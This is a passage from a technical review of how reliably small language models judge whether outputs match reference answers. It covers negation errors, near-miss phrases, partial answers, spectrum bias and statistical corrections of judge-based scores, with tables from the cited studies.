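The closest evidence comes from Liu's retrieval test. Each text contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", among other sentences of the same form. Sentences about other things did almost no harm, but those that gave the river a different code did a great deal. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models found the right code 97 to 100 percent of the time when no sentence gave the river a different code, and 25 to 52 percent of the time when at least one did.

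Some of that loss was unavoidable, because a text with two codes for the river has no single right answer. A perfect reader would have to guess, which halves the probability of the right code with one rival code and cuts it to a seventh with six. Qwen2.5 1.5B did worse. Its average loss at 2,048 tokens means the probability fell to about a quarter with one rival and about 3 percent with six or more.

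The closest thing to a rival in a judge prompt is a near miss, an example that shares most of its words with the new case but needs a different verdict. If resemblance confuses small judges, the most instructive examples could also do the most harm. This is only an analogy, though, because a solved example doesn't contradict the new case the way two codes for the same river contradict each other.

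Guidelines can clash with the standard a judge already applies. Besides the lenient instruction described earlier, Laddha and colleagues tried telling judges to be strict. This cut Phi-4-mini's accuracy from 87.6 to 75.7 percent when the judge reasoned at length, but only from 88.2 to 86.9 percent when it answered in one word. They think the instruction led the judge to doubt correct answers, which would make the extra errors false negatives.

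Qwen3 14B's one-word verdicts, by contrast, hardly changed with any of their six instructions. Laddha and colleagues count this as robustness. Someone who wants guidelines to change a judge's verdicts may see it differently, because the judge could have ignored the instructions. Or the answers may have left little room to be strict or lenient, since many were numbers or multiple-choice letters.

### Answer format and unreadable verdicts

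Sometimes a judge gives the right verdict, but the program that reads it records the wrong one. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Flaw or Artifact?* how large this effect can be for models that answer questions. They gave Gemma-2 9B the same science questions with twelve different prompts. When a fixed rule scored the model by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, its measured accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 percent, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Gemini 2.0 Flash read the written answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

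On math problems, a carefully written program that simplified formulas before comparing them gave results about as stable as the language model's.

Programs that read a judge's verdicts can fail in the same way. A program that searches the reply for "correct" will also find it inside "incorrect", so it counts rejections as acceptances. A program that counts every unreadable reply as a rejection creates false negatives. A long prompt makes these failures more likely if it asks for an explanation or offers extra verdicts such as "maybe correct".

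Laddha and colleagues report the share of readable verdicts separately from accuracy, which shows how much unreadable replies matter for small judges. Llama-3.2 1B was 22 points less accurate with a limit of ten output tokens than with a limit of 8,192, but unreadable replies explain at most 6 of those points. Qwen3 0.6B gave more unreadable verdicts at the higher limit, 4.7 percent compared with 1.9 percent at ten tokens. For the other eleven judges tested at both limits, at least 99 percent of verdicts were readable. Parsing is therefore mainly a worry for the smallest models, provided the parser is as careful as theirs, which tries six ways of finding a verdict.

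Reasoning models that always think before answering are an exception. When limited to ten output tokens, they use them all on thinking and never reach a verdict, so a study that didn't check for this would score them near zero.

Format rules can also interfere with the task. Kutomanov describes an experiment by Mittal (2026) in which a rule about answer format cut one model's accuracy on school arithmetic from 93 to 27 percent. A program checked the answers, so it may have marked some correct ones wrong because it couldn't read them.

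### More reasoning in the output

Long prompts often ask for step-by-step reasoning, which lets a small judge work through more before giving a verdict but also gives it more chances to make mistakes. Laddha and colleagues tested thirteen judges with short and long prompts, collecting 64,824 verdicts per judge at each length.

| Judge | Accuracy, ten tokens | Accuracy, up to 8,192 tokens | Change (points) |
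|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 43.2% | 65.5% | +22.4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 67.9% | 76.4% | +8.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 73.9% | 79.9% | +6.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.5% | 86.6% | +9.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 77.7% | 76.9% | −0.8 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 79.8% | 81.8% | +2.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 84.1% | 86.0% | +1.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 86.8% | 83.7% | −3.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 87.6% | 87.8% | +0.3 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 88.2% | 87.6% | −0.6 |
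| Qwen3 8B | 89.0% | 87.4% | −1.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 89.5% | 87.9% | −1.6 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 89.6% | 87.2% | −2.4 |

Five of the six judges that scored below 80 percent with ten tokens improved when they could reason, while five of the seven stronger judges got slightly worse. This is the opposite of what we would expect if extra reasoning mainly confused weak judges.

The type of question also mattered. Eight of the thirteen judges did better with a quick verdict on math, where they can usually compare two numbers, while eight did better with a long verdict on general reasoning. With a long verdict, Qwen3 4B improved from 71.4 to 94.6 percent on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Jayarao and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since their judges had no reference answer in the plain setup and gained about 10 points from thinking.

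The prompts also differed. The quick setting's prompt told the judge to look only at the final answer, while the other asked for step-by-step reasoning. The program compared only final answers, so a judge that rejected a right answer for its faulty reasoning would lose accuracy, as with Vaugrante and Hagendorff's long prompt. This may explain some of the losses on math.

Laddha and colleagues also suggest that reasoning can make a judge easier to sway with instructions. With reasoning, the gap between the most and least helpful instruction grew from 1.1 to 11.7 points for Phi-4-mini, and slightly for Phi-4 and Qwen3 14B. But the effect isn't general, since the gap shrank for the other two judges in that test, from 10.5 to 6.2 points for Llama-3.1 8B and from 1.4 to 0.3 for Qwen3 4B.

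### An experiment to separate the causes

None of these studies varies all the suspected causes with the same small judges and the same cases. An experiment that did could compare the following prompts.

| Possible cause | Prompts to compare | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Short prompt; short prompt with neutral sentences up to the length of the long one | More errors with the filler |
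| Number of rules | All rules at once; the same rules one at a time | More errors with all at once |
| Last label | Six balanced examples ending in "yes"; the same six ending in "no" | More acceptances after "yes" |
| Frequent label | Five "yes" and one "no"; one "yes" and five "no" | More acceptances with five "yes" |
| Content of examples | Six balanced examples; the same six with every label reversed | More errors with reversed labels |
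| Reasoning | One-word verdict; reasoning, then a verdict | Different errors with the same instructions |

Reversing all six labels keeps three of each but mislabels every example. A judge that learns its standard from the examples should do much worse. One that only counts labels should hardly change, as long as the last label is the same in both versions.

In the comparison of rules, a program that accepts only outputs that pass every separate question adds false negatives, as it does with checklists. The prompt with all the rules should therefore also ask for a separate answer to each rule, so that the same program can combine the answers.

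The rules should state only what the human markers already assume, so that none of them changes the right verdict.

For each prompt, the results should list false positives, false negatives and unreadable replies separately. Detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 20 to 30 percent takes about 290 wrong outputs per prompt if each prompt gets different cases, and usually fewer if all prompts share them. With 300 wrong and 300 correct outputs, testing ten prompts takes 6,000 verdicts per judge, plus the extra calls for separate rules. That is less than a tenth of the number Laddha and colleagues collected for each judge at a single output length.

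## Negations, degrees and phrases inside phrases

Some wrong outputs look almost exactly like the right answer. A simple way to measure the resemblance between two texts is to divide the number of distinct words they share by the total number of distinct words across both.

| First text | Second text | Shared words | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| evidence of rejection | no evidence of rejection | 3 of 4 | no |
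| no rejection, chronic changes | no rejection | 2 of 4 | partly |
| severe fibrosis | mild fibrosis | 1 of 3 | no |
| heart attack | myocardial infarction | 0 of 4 | yes |

A judge that relied on this measure alone would accept the first pair, a contradiction, and reject the last, a perfect match. Language models do more than count words, but shared words may still influence their judgments. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Light or Light Traffic?*, asked GPT-4 Turbo to rate how closely "access road" and "road access" are related. The model correctly explained the difference between the two phrases and then rated them 95 out of 100, while people gave them 68. The phrases are also related in meaning, so the shared words may not fully explain the high rating.

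### A "not" in the text

Current models still often miss negations. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) added "not" to questions that a model had answered correctly, such as "What is the capital of Spain?". The model fails if it still answers "Madrid".

Llama-3.1 8B repeated its answer in 71 percent of cases, Gemma 3 4B in 61 percent and Qwen3.5 9B in 47 percent. Larger Gemma models repeated their answers less often, in 53 percent of cases with 12 billion parameters and 37 percent with 27 billion. But commercial models had the same problem. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer in 52 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40 percent.

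The models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident of it. Yoon and colleagues traced this to how a model handles the "not", which weakens the original answer and strengthens an alternative the model favors. If the original answer is strong enough, the model still gives it. When the researchers doubled the effect of the negation on selected neurons in Gemma 3 12B, the model stopped repeating the original answer in 41 percent of the failed cases.

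These are not false positive rates. A model might take "What is not the capital of Spain?" for a typing error, and a judge only has to notice a negation, not think of another city. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a closer test, in which four judges with 7 to 14 billion parameters decided whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. Given one random case of each kind, the judges scored the statement that followed higher 86 percent of the time (this is the AUROC, and guessing gives 50 percent). So small judges can usually tell agreement from contradiction, though the contradictions in this test took many forms besides an added "not".

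*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that accuracy differed greatly depending on whether the same negation was written as a prefix or with the word "not". A judge that handles "not likely" could therefore fail on "unlikely".

None of these studies measures how often a small judge accepts two texts as matching when they differ by a single "not". Anyone with a list of reference phrases can easily measure this by adding or removing a "no" in each phrase, asking the judge to compare the two versions, and counting every acceptance as a false positive.

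### A "not" in the question

The judge's own prompt can also contain a negation. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, asked 14 judges whether a text has a property and, separately, whether it lacks that property, for example "Is the following TEXT toxic?" and "Is the following TEXT non-toxic?" Answering "yes" to both questions, or "no" to both, is a contradiction. The table shows how often, in percent, nine of the judges contradicted themselves. In the jailbreak task, the judge decides whether a reply gives real help toward a forbidden goal.

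| Judge | Truthfulness | Jailbreaks | Toxicity | Grammar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 59 | 80 | 34 | 92 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 67 | 54 | 50 | 20 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 85 | 63 | 45 | 45 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22 | 33 | 6 | 6 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 24 | 41 | 7 | 23 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 18 | 13 | 71 | 4 | 26 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 12 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9 | 11 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
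| GPT-5-mini | 6 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 6 |

A judge that answered at random would contradict itself half the time, so the three smallest judges were about as consistent as random guessing, or less. Contradiction rates drop sharply above 3 billion parameters, but not smoothly. Qwen2.5 14B contradicted itself on 71 percent of the toxicity cases, against 6 percent for the 7B model from the same family. Random variation between runs explains little of the inconsistency, at least in the best judges, since GPT-5-mini changed its verdict in only 0.8 percent of cases when Hwang and colleagues repeated the same prompt.

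A judge's tendency to say "yes" or "no" determines which errors a negated question causes. Qwen2.5 3B tended to say "no" regardless of the wording. Its published totals imply that it said "no" to both a question and its negation in about 48 percent of cases, and "yes" to both in about 11 percent. A habitual "no" rejects good answers when the question is "Is the answer truthful?" but accepts bad ones when the question is "Is the answer not truthful?" Negating the question can therefore make a strict judge lenient, even if the model and the standard stay the same.

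A model can answer "yes" and "no" about equally often overall and still give contradictory answers. Llama-3.2 1B answered "yes" almost exactly half the time across the four tasks, yet it had the highest average rate of contradictions.

Jang and colleagues found a similar effect when judges marked their own answers without a reference. When the question changed from "Is the proposed answer correct?" to "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", the average AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.67. On trivia questions, Qwen2.5 7B fell from 0.84 to 0.43, slightly worse than guessing. Its answers to the two wordings agreed in only 34 percent of cases. Qwen2.5 14B stayed at 0.85 on trivia questions.

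Under the negated question, the models apparently judged the answers about as well as under the ordinary one, but failed to express that judgment with the right word. Jang and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the numbers inside each model just before it gave its verdict, and removed the part that reflects how the model has to word its reply. This formula reached an AUROC of 0.80 under the negated question, close to the 0.82 under the ordinary one. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) similarly describes models that react to negation internally but still give wrong outputs.

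The same problem arises when the answer format is reversed: when the prompt told the judge to reply "No" for a correct answer, its AUROC fell to 0.62. The safest question is therefore a positive one in which "yes" means "accept". This change does not lengthen the prompt, and it addresses the cause better than adding a guideline about reading carefully would.

Judges that check images against a description have this weakness too. Negating the question should always change the answer, but in *NegT2IBench* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL 7B changed its answer in only 41 percent of cases, and the newer Qwen3-VL 32B did so in 78 percent. Negated questions lowered six such judges' agreement with people by 8 to 19 points, including 17 points for one of the two largest.

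### Degree and type

"Severe fibrosis" and "mild fibrosis" name the same condition, so a judge that checks whether the phrases are about the same thing will output "yes". The right verdict is "no" wherever the degree matters, as it does in a diagnosis, and one line in the prompt can state this. *A Semi-Automated Annotation Workflow for Paediatric Histopathology Reports Using Small Language Models* (Vijayaraghavan, Kawatra and colleagues, 2026) reports that a rule with "severe x" and "mild x" as its example improved small judges' verdicts on pairs of kidney biopsy phrases.

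A later prompt by Vijayaraghavan and colleagues dropped the severity example and told the judge to go by "the nouns, adjectives, or numbers". With this prompt, Llama-3.2 3B still had trouble distinguishing rejection grade 1A from 1B, global from segmental sclerosis, and rejection caused by T cells from rejection caused by antibodies. It occasionally even confused acute with chronic rejection. They do not report error rates by type of pair and did not try the severity example on this judge, so it is unclear how many of these mistakes the example would have prevented.

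The example might not prevent most of these false positives. It shows that a word of degree can change the verdict, but it can't supply the medical knowledge behind every other difference. 1A and 1B differ by a single letter, but separating global from segmental sclerosis requires knowledge that global means scarring of a whole filtering unit of the kidney and segmental means scarring of a part. The example could also lead the judge to reject any pair with different words of degree, including "severe" and "marked", which often mean the same.

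Adding many more examples may not help either. Meng and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo whether two phrases, such as "local circuit" and "community competitions", mean the same in a given sentence. Its accuracy rose from 62.1 percent without examples to 70.8 percent with two, then fell to 69.9 percent with four and 67.6 percent with eight. GPT-4 Turbo did slightly better without examples (73.7 percent) than with eight (72.7 percent). Accuracy does not show which kind of error changed.

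### Partial answers and nested phrases

The best measurements of partial answers come from Thakur and colleagues' 2024 trivia experiment, in which they counted the types of error in Llama-2 7B's answers. Their sample question is to name the five Tudor monarchs other than Lady Jane Grey. The last two columns are the false positive rates that follow from their figures.

| Type of wrong answer | Sample answer | GPT-4 Turbo accepted | Llama-3 70B accepted |
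|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong person or thing | Henry VII, James I, Edward VI, Mary I and Elizabeth I | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| Under-specified | Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth | 66.1% | 76.7% |
| Too few names | Henry VII, Edward VI, Mary I and James I | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| Too many names | The five monarchs and James I | 9.9% | 9.9% |

The third and fourth rows rest on few answers, since each type made up less than 3 percent of the errors. Under-specified answers were common, at 37 percent. (The shares add up to more than 100 percent, so some answers apparently had more than one fault.)

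Neither of these judges is small. They also may not have misunderstood the answers, because the 58-token prompt, which they apparently received, has no rule about partial answers. A reader who sees "Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" in a list of Tudors knows who they are, and a judge without a rule could reasonably accept the answer. The 245-token prompt has such a rule, but Thakur and colleagues don't break down its results by type of error.

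So a large part of the problem is the standard, and there are at least three that a user might want. The first is equivalence, where the output and the reference each state everything the other does. The other two are containment in one direction, where the output states everything in the reference or the reference states everything in the output. The table applies these standards to the reference "no rejection, chronic changes".

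| Output | Equivalent to the reference | Contains the reference | Contained in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| chronic changes without rejection | yes | yes | yes |
| no rejection | no | no | yes |
| no rejection, chronic changes, mild fibrosis | no | yes | no |
| no rejection, acute changes | no | no | no |

"Similar" has no column because it has no fixed answer. All four outputs are similar to the reference to some degree, so a judge that accepted every one would still be following its prompt. The final prompt that Vijayaraghavan and colleagues wrote for their kidney biopsy phrases has this problem. It used the words "equivalent or similar concepts", which don't specify whether the standard is strict or loose. They also saw their judge's verdicts on nested phrases change the most between prompts.

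A model may not judge similarity the way people do. When Meng and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to rate the relatedness of 3,335 pairs on a scale of 0 to 100, it gave 1,725 of them a rating of 65. People's ratings were spread around the middle of the scale.

Published judge prompts choose different standards:

- *SciEGQA* (2025) tells the judge to reject answers that leave out required information.
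- *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) allows extra details as long as they don't change or contradict the answer.
- *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) accepts an answer that is a subset of another, unless the question asks for a specific number of items.

With the question "Who are Barack Obama's children?" and the reference "Malia and Sasha", the first prompt should lead a judge to reject the answer "Malia". Under the third prompt, the verdict depends on whether the judge thinks the question asks for both children. False positive rates from studies with different standards are therefore hard to compare.

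Even a prompt with examples can be unclear. The prompt in *Cortex* (2026) lists "Malia." as an incorrect answer to this question. But according to the prompt, its incorrect examples are wrong because they contradict the reference or repeat themselves, and "Malia." does neither. A judge that follows the example will reject partial answers, while one that follows the explanation may accept them.

*Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022) provides data for testing these distinctions. It counts an answer as equivalent if it has at least as much relevant information as the reference and no more irrelevant information. A fuller answer can therefore pass, but the original reference would fail if the two were swapped. A judge that gave the same verdict on such a pair in both orders would be wrong in one of them. Where several people rated an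 answer, they all agreed in more than 88 percent of cases, so people can apply a written rule like this fairly consistently.

*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) uses a third label, "partially supported", for answers that are true but cover only part of the reference. Some of these answers are the first half of a list. The fully supported answers are exact copies of the reference, which makes them easier to recognize than real answers would be. Still, the extra label lets a user see partial answers separately and decide later whether to accept them.

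### Comparing the remedies

A rule in the prompt is the natural way to supply a missing standard. For example, "Answer 'no' if either text leaves out a finding that the other contains" settles how to judge a phrase nested inside a longer one. But a rule can't give a judge knowledge that it lacks, and small models cope badly with many rules, so it makes sense to save rules for distinctions that code can't check.

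Code is better for differences that have a fixed written form. A program can compare two rejection grades and reject the pair if one is 1A and the other 1B, regardless of the rest of the phrase. It can also accept identical texts immediately, as Vijayaraghavan and colleagues did after small judges failed on some exact matches.

A program that searches for the reference inside the output relies entirely on overlap, so it finds "rejection" in "no rejection" and accepts the output. In Thakur and colleagues' experiment, a program of this kind had a Scott's pi of only 0.64, although it ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did. A program that looks for words such as "no" and "without" can flag a pair when only one text has them. It shouldn't reject the pair by itself, because "no rejection" and "rejection absent" mean the same thing.

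Running the judge again with the two texts swapped, and accepting a pair only if it returns "yes" both times, removes only the false positives that depend on order, and many do not. Suppose a judge accepts 30 percent of wrong pairs in either order. If its errors in the two orders were independent, the rule would cut the false positive rate to 9 percent. If it made the same errors both times, the rate would stay at 30 percent. Near misses are probably closer to the second case, because "severe fibrosis" and "mild fibrosis" differ by the same word whichever comes first.

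Asking first whether text A states everything in text B, and then whether B states everything in A, should help more with nested phrases. Two "yes" answers mean that the texts are equivalent, one means that one phrase is contained in the other, and none means that they differ. If a judge got each question right 95 percent of the time, independently, it would accept about 90 percent of equivalent pairs (0.95²) and about 5 percent of nested ones (0.05 × 0.95). These figures are invented, and a small judge that relies on overlap might do much worse on the second question. The method also doubles the number of calls.

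A user could instead ask both the positive and the negated question and send contradictory verdicts to a person. Based on Hwang and colleagues' figures, that person would have to recheck about a quarter of the cases with Llama-3.1 8B, and the method would still miss every case where the judge gives wrong but consistent verdicts.

The last remedy replaces the prompted judge with a small trained classifier. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 210 million parameters that takes a question, a reference and an answer, and outputs only the probability that the answer is correct. The model follows no instructions, so it has no guidelines to misread. They trained it on about a million answers that a large language model had labeled. Eleven people checked the labels in a sample and agreed with 97.5 percent of them.

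The table gives accuracy against the large model's labels, averaged over the tasks in each group. The prompted judges answered directly, without reasoning first.

| Judge | Multiple choice | Answers from a passage | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that extracts and compares answers | 88.8% | 73.0% | 87.3% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, prompted | 55.3% | 69.3% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, fine-tuned | 92.6% | 88.8% | 91.4% |
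| Gemma 3 12B, prompted | 97.4% | 88.3% | 94.5% |
| Qwen3 14B, prompted | 98.0% | 84.5% | 94.9% |
| BERT-as-a-Judge | 97.7% | 89.2% | 93.9% |

The classifier matched prompted judges about 60 times its size, and it takes about a fifth of a second per answer on a laptop processor. Its lead on answers from a passage came from the two tasks that supplied training data. On the other two, Gemma 3 12B was 2 to 4 points better. The classifier's accuracy on this group of answers fell to 84.2 percent without the question, as when a judge compares two bare phrases.

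Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also tried a combination that takes less compute, in which the program runs first and the classifier runs only on answers the program can't parse. On answers from a passage, this scored 75.2 percent, barely above the program alone. A check in code should therefore settle only the cases where it is almost never wrong.

A classifier's probability gives the user a direct way to control false positives. If a false positive does k times as much harm as a false negative, and p is the probability that the answer is correct, accepting it risks a harm of k × (1 − p) and rejecting it risks p. Accepting is better when

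p > k / (k + 1)

If a wrong diagnosis does four times as much harm as a missed one, the probability threshold is 0.8. This threshold works only if the probabilities are accurate. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that theirs were close to accurate on exam answers, and nearly perfect after a small correction, but a hospital would have to check the accuracy again on its own phrases.

A classifier would also need its own training data. It learns whatever standard its labels follow, and none of the 15 tasks in this study was built around pairs that differ by a "not" or a grade. Training on 100,000 labeled answers instead of a million took about two hours on a graphics card and was enough for multiple choice and math, but results on answers from a passage still improved with more data. A program could easily produce that many near misses by adding negations and swapping grades, but someone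 with medical knowledge would still have to decide which altered phrases differ in meaning.

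## Why a judge that passes its test can accept too much on real data

A false positive rate is an average. It mixes wrong outputs that a judge nearly always rejects with wrong outputs that it often accepts, and each kind counts in proportion to how often it occurs:

false positive rate = w₁ × f₁ + w₂ × f₂ + …

Each w is the share of wrong outputs of one kind, and each f is the share of that kind that the judge accepts. If the mix of wrong outputs changes, the false positive rate changes, even with the same model and prompt.

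Suppose a judge accepts 2 percent of unrelated phrases and 50 percent of near misses.

| | Unrelated | Near misses | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 50 = 6.8% |
| Real output | 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 50 = 40.4% |

These rates are invented, but GPT-4 Turbo's rates for wrong names and under-specified answers were just as far apart in the trivia experiment by Thakur and colleagues.

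Test sets can easily contain too many unrelated pairs, because the quickest way to make a wrong pair is to match a phrase from one report with a phrase from another. A model given the right report rarely produces an unrelated phrase. It is more likely to drop a "no" or half of a finding, and a judge that relies on shared words tends to accept these errors.

Which prompt looks better can also depend on the mix of unrelated phrases and near misses. Suppose prompt A accepts 1 percent of unrelated phrases and 50 percent of near misses, while prompt B accepts 6 percent and 25 percent. Prompt A has the lower false positive rate on the test set, at 5.9 percent against 7.9, but prompt B has the lower rate on the real output, at 21.2 percent against 40.2.

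### The spectrum effect in medicine

Medical researchers have studied this problem since 1978, when Ransohoff and Feinstein pointed out that a diagnostic test can look better than it is if studied in too narrow a range of patients. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains that false positives come from conditions very similar to the one the test is for. For example, a blood marker for heart failure can also be high in people with kidney failure.

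They illustrate the effect with an imaginary test for bacterial infection in patients with cold symptoms. One study compares 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and the test is right 97 percent of the time in both groups. In the general population, the test detects only 72 percent of infections, and its false positive rate is 8 percent instead of 3. If 10 percent of a doctor's patients with symptoms are infected, a patient who tests positive has a 78 percent chance of being infected according to the study's figures, but only a 50 percent chance according to the general population figures.

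*Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* (Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect in Covid antibody tests. The researchers started with 856 blood samples from randomly chosen residents of a German town, then removed the 241 with borderline antibody levels. Without those samples, one test's detection rate for positive cases rose by nearly 10 percentage points, and another's rose by about 7 points to 100 percent. The new figures closely resembled those the manufacturers had published.

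False positive rates hardly changed in that study because the difficult samples were mostly weak positives. A judge can have the same trouble with correct outputs. If the two items in every correct test pair are nearly identical, the test won't show that the judge rejects "myocardial infarction" as a match for "heart attack".

### What this does to a model's score

People often use a judge to score another model, by reporting the share of outputs that the judge accepts. That share depends on both of the judge's error rates:

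measured pass rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Here p is the true share of correct outputs, TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of correct outputs that the judge accepts, and FPR is the false positive rate. The table shows the scores of a weak and a strong model when the judge accepts 90 percent of correct outputs.

| | True share correct | Score if FPR is 6.8% | Score if FPR is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
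| Weak model | 50% | 48.4% | 65% |
| Strong model | 80% | 73.4% | 80% |
| Difference | 30 points | 25 points | 15 points |

The measured difference between the models is the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR, the gap used earlier to tell a stricter judge from a worse one, also called Youden's J. With an FPR of 40 percent, J is 0.5, so the strong model's measured lead is half its true lead. Of the outputs this judge accepts from the weak model, 31 percent (20 of every 65) are wrong.

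The strong model's score of 80 percent happens to be right, but only because the errors cancel. In 100 outputs, the judge wrongly accepts 8 and wrongly rejects 8. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that every imperfect judge has one such point, at

p = FPR / (FPR + FNR)

where FNR is the false negative rate. The judge overrates models below this point and underrates models above it. The formula is the same as for the leniency estimate of Thakur and colleagues, which gives that estimate a second meaning. Llama-3.1 8B had a value of 0.82, so it would pull every model's score toward 82 percent.

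### Correcting the score

Solving the pass-rate formula for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

p = (measured pass rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the weak model, the formula gives (0.65 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.50, which is correct. To use the formula, someone has to estimate both rates from outputs that people have marked.

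*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction requires the judge to accept correct outputs more often than wrong ones. The correction also requires the judge to have the same two rates on the marked outputs as on the outputs it is scoring, which is much harder to guarantee. Correcting the weak model's score with the test set's FPR of 6.8 percent would give (0.65 − 0.068) / (0.90 − 0.068), or 70 percent. The true share of correct outputs is 50 percent, so the corrected score is further off than the raw score of 65 percent.

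Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of correct answers differs between the marked outputs and the real ones. A test set that is half correct and half wrong can therefore be used for a model that is right 90 percent of the time. But the correction doesn't cover a change in what is wrong with the outputs, which alters the false positive rate itself. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that features such as length and style could break their assumption, and suggest estimating the rates separately for groups such as short and long answers. This is harder for near misses, because a person has to look at new outputs to tell which ones are near misses.

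*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured how much the rates vary in practice. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read solutions to multiple-choice exam questions and decided whether the reasoning led to the right answer. They saw neither the final answer nor a reference, and the prompt was always the same. The table gives the percentage of wrong solutions that each judge accepted.

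| Subject | Mistral Large judging Gemma 3 12B | Mistral Large judging Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 4 31B judging Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 4 31B judging Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 36.3 | 20.4 | 10.9 | 8.5 |
| Math | 49.1 | 43.1 | 23.6 | 24.8 |
| Biology | 65.2 | 60.5 | 56.5 | 44.7 |
| Law | 72.1 | 65.8 | 37.6 | 36.3 |

With one prompt, Mistral Large's false positive rate ranged from 20 to 72 percent across subjects. It was most lenient in law, while Gemma 4 31B was most lenient in biology.

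In biology, correcting one model's score with another model's error rates made the comparison between them less accurate. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw scores from the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. When Fiedler corrected both scores with error rates estimated only from Qwen's answers, the gap grew to 33 points, with a 95 percent interval of 19 to 49 points. Qwen's rates didn't fit Gemma because the judge had accepted 98.8 percent of Qwen's correct solutions but only 74.6 percent of Gemma's.

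Corrections are also unreliable when matches are rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to find similar pairs among 65,704 pairs from reviews of scientific papers. On labeled pairs, the judge recognized 61 of 70 similar ones and wrongly accepted 3 of 94 dissimilar ones, a false positive rate of 3.2 percent. If it had accepted 5 percent of the 65,704 pairs, the corrected share of similar pairs would have been 2.1 percent, and most of the accepted pairs would have been mistakes. Whenever the judge accepted less than 3.2 percent, the correction gave a negative share, which the study replaced with zero.

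### Whether the judge saves any work

A corrected score inherits the uncertainty of the rates that go into it. When the judge has scored a very large number of outputs, the variance of the corrected p is about

[(1 − p)² × FPR × (1 − FPR) / m₀ + p² × TPR × (1 − TPR) / m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

where m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct outputs that people have marked. A small gap between the two rates makes the denominator small and the uncertainty large.

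Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare this correction with a simpler method, prediction-powered inference. People and the judge mark the same random sample of outputs. If the judge's pass rate on the sample is 15 points too high, the method subtracts 15 points from the judge's pass rate on all the outputs. A refined version, PPI++, also chooses how much weight to give the judge. The paper proves that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the older correction in large samples.

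The table applies their formulas to a model that is right half the time. The figures are 95 percent margins of error in percentage points. In each case, people have marked 100 random outputs.

| Method | Judge with TPR 90%, FPR 40% | Judge with TPR 95%, FPR 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Human marks only, no judge | ±9.8 | ±9.8 |
| Rogan and Gladen's correction | ±15.9 | ±4.7 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±9.3 | ±4.4 |
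| PPI++ | ±8.3 | ±4.3 |

With the lenient judge, the older correction is worse than ignoring the judge and using the 100 human marks alone, and even the best method barely improves on those marks. The accurate judge cuts the margin by more than half. Lee and colleagues show that, for a judge that is equally good with correct and wrong outputs, their correction starts to help when the judge gets at least about 85 percent of each right. They tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two replies, and none was good enough for the correction to help. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier set of comparisons.

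Prediction-powered inference requires the marked outputs to be a random sample of the outputs being scored, so a curated test set won't work.

### How much judges accept in real use

The most worrying figures come from *Beyond Consensus* by Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), who collected 366 incorrect programs by high-school students and had language models write feedback on each. The wrong feedback therefore contains mistakes that models really made. People spent about 200 hours marking the feedback from five models, and marks for a sixth already existed. Then 14 models judged the feedback.

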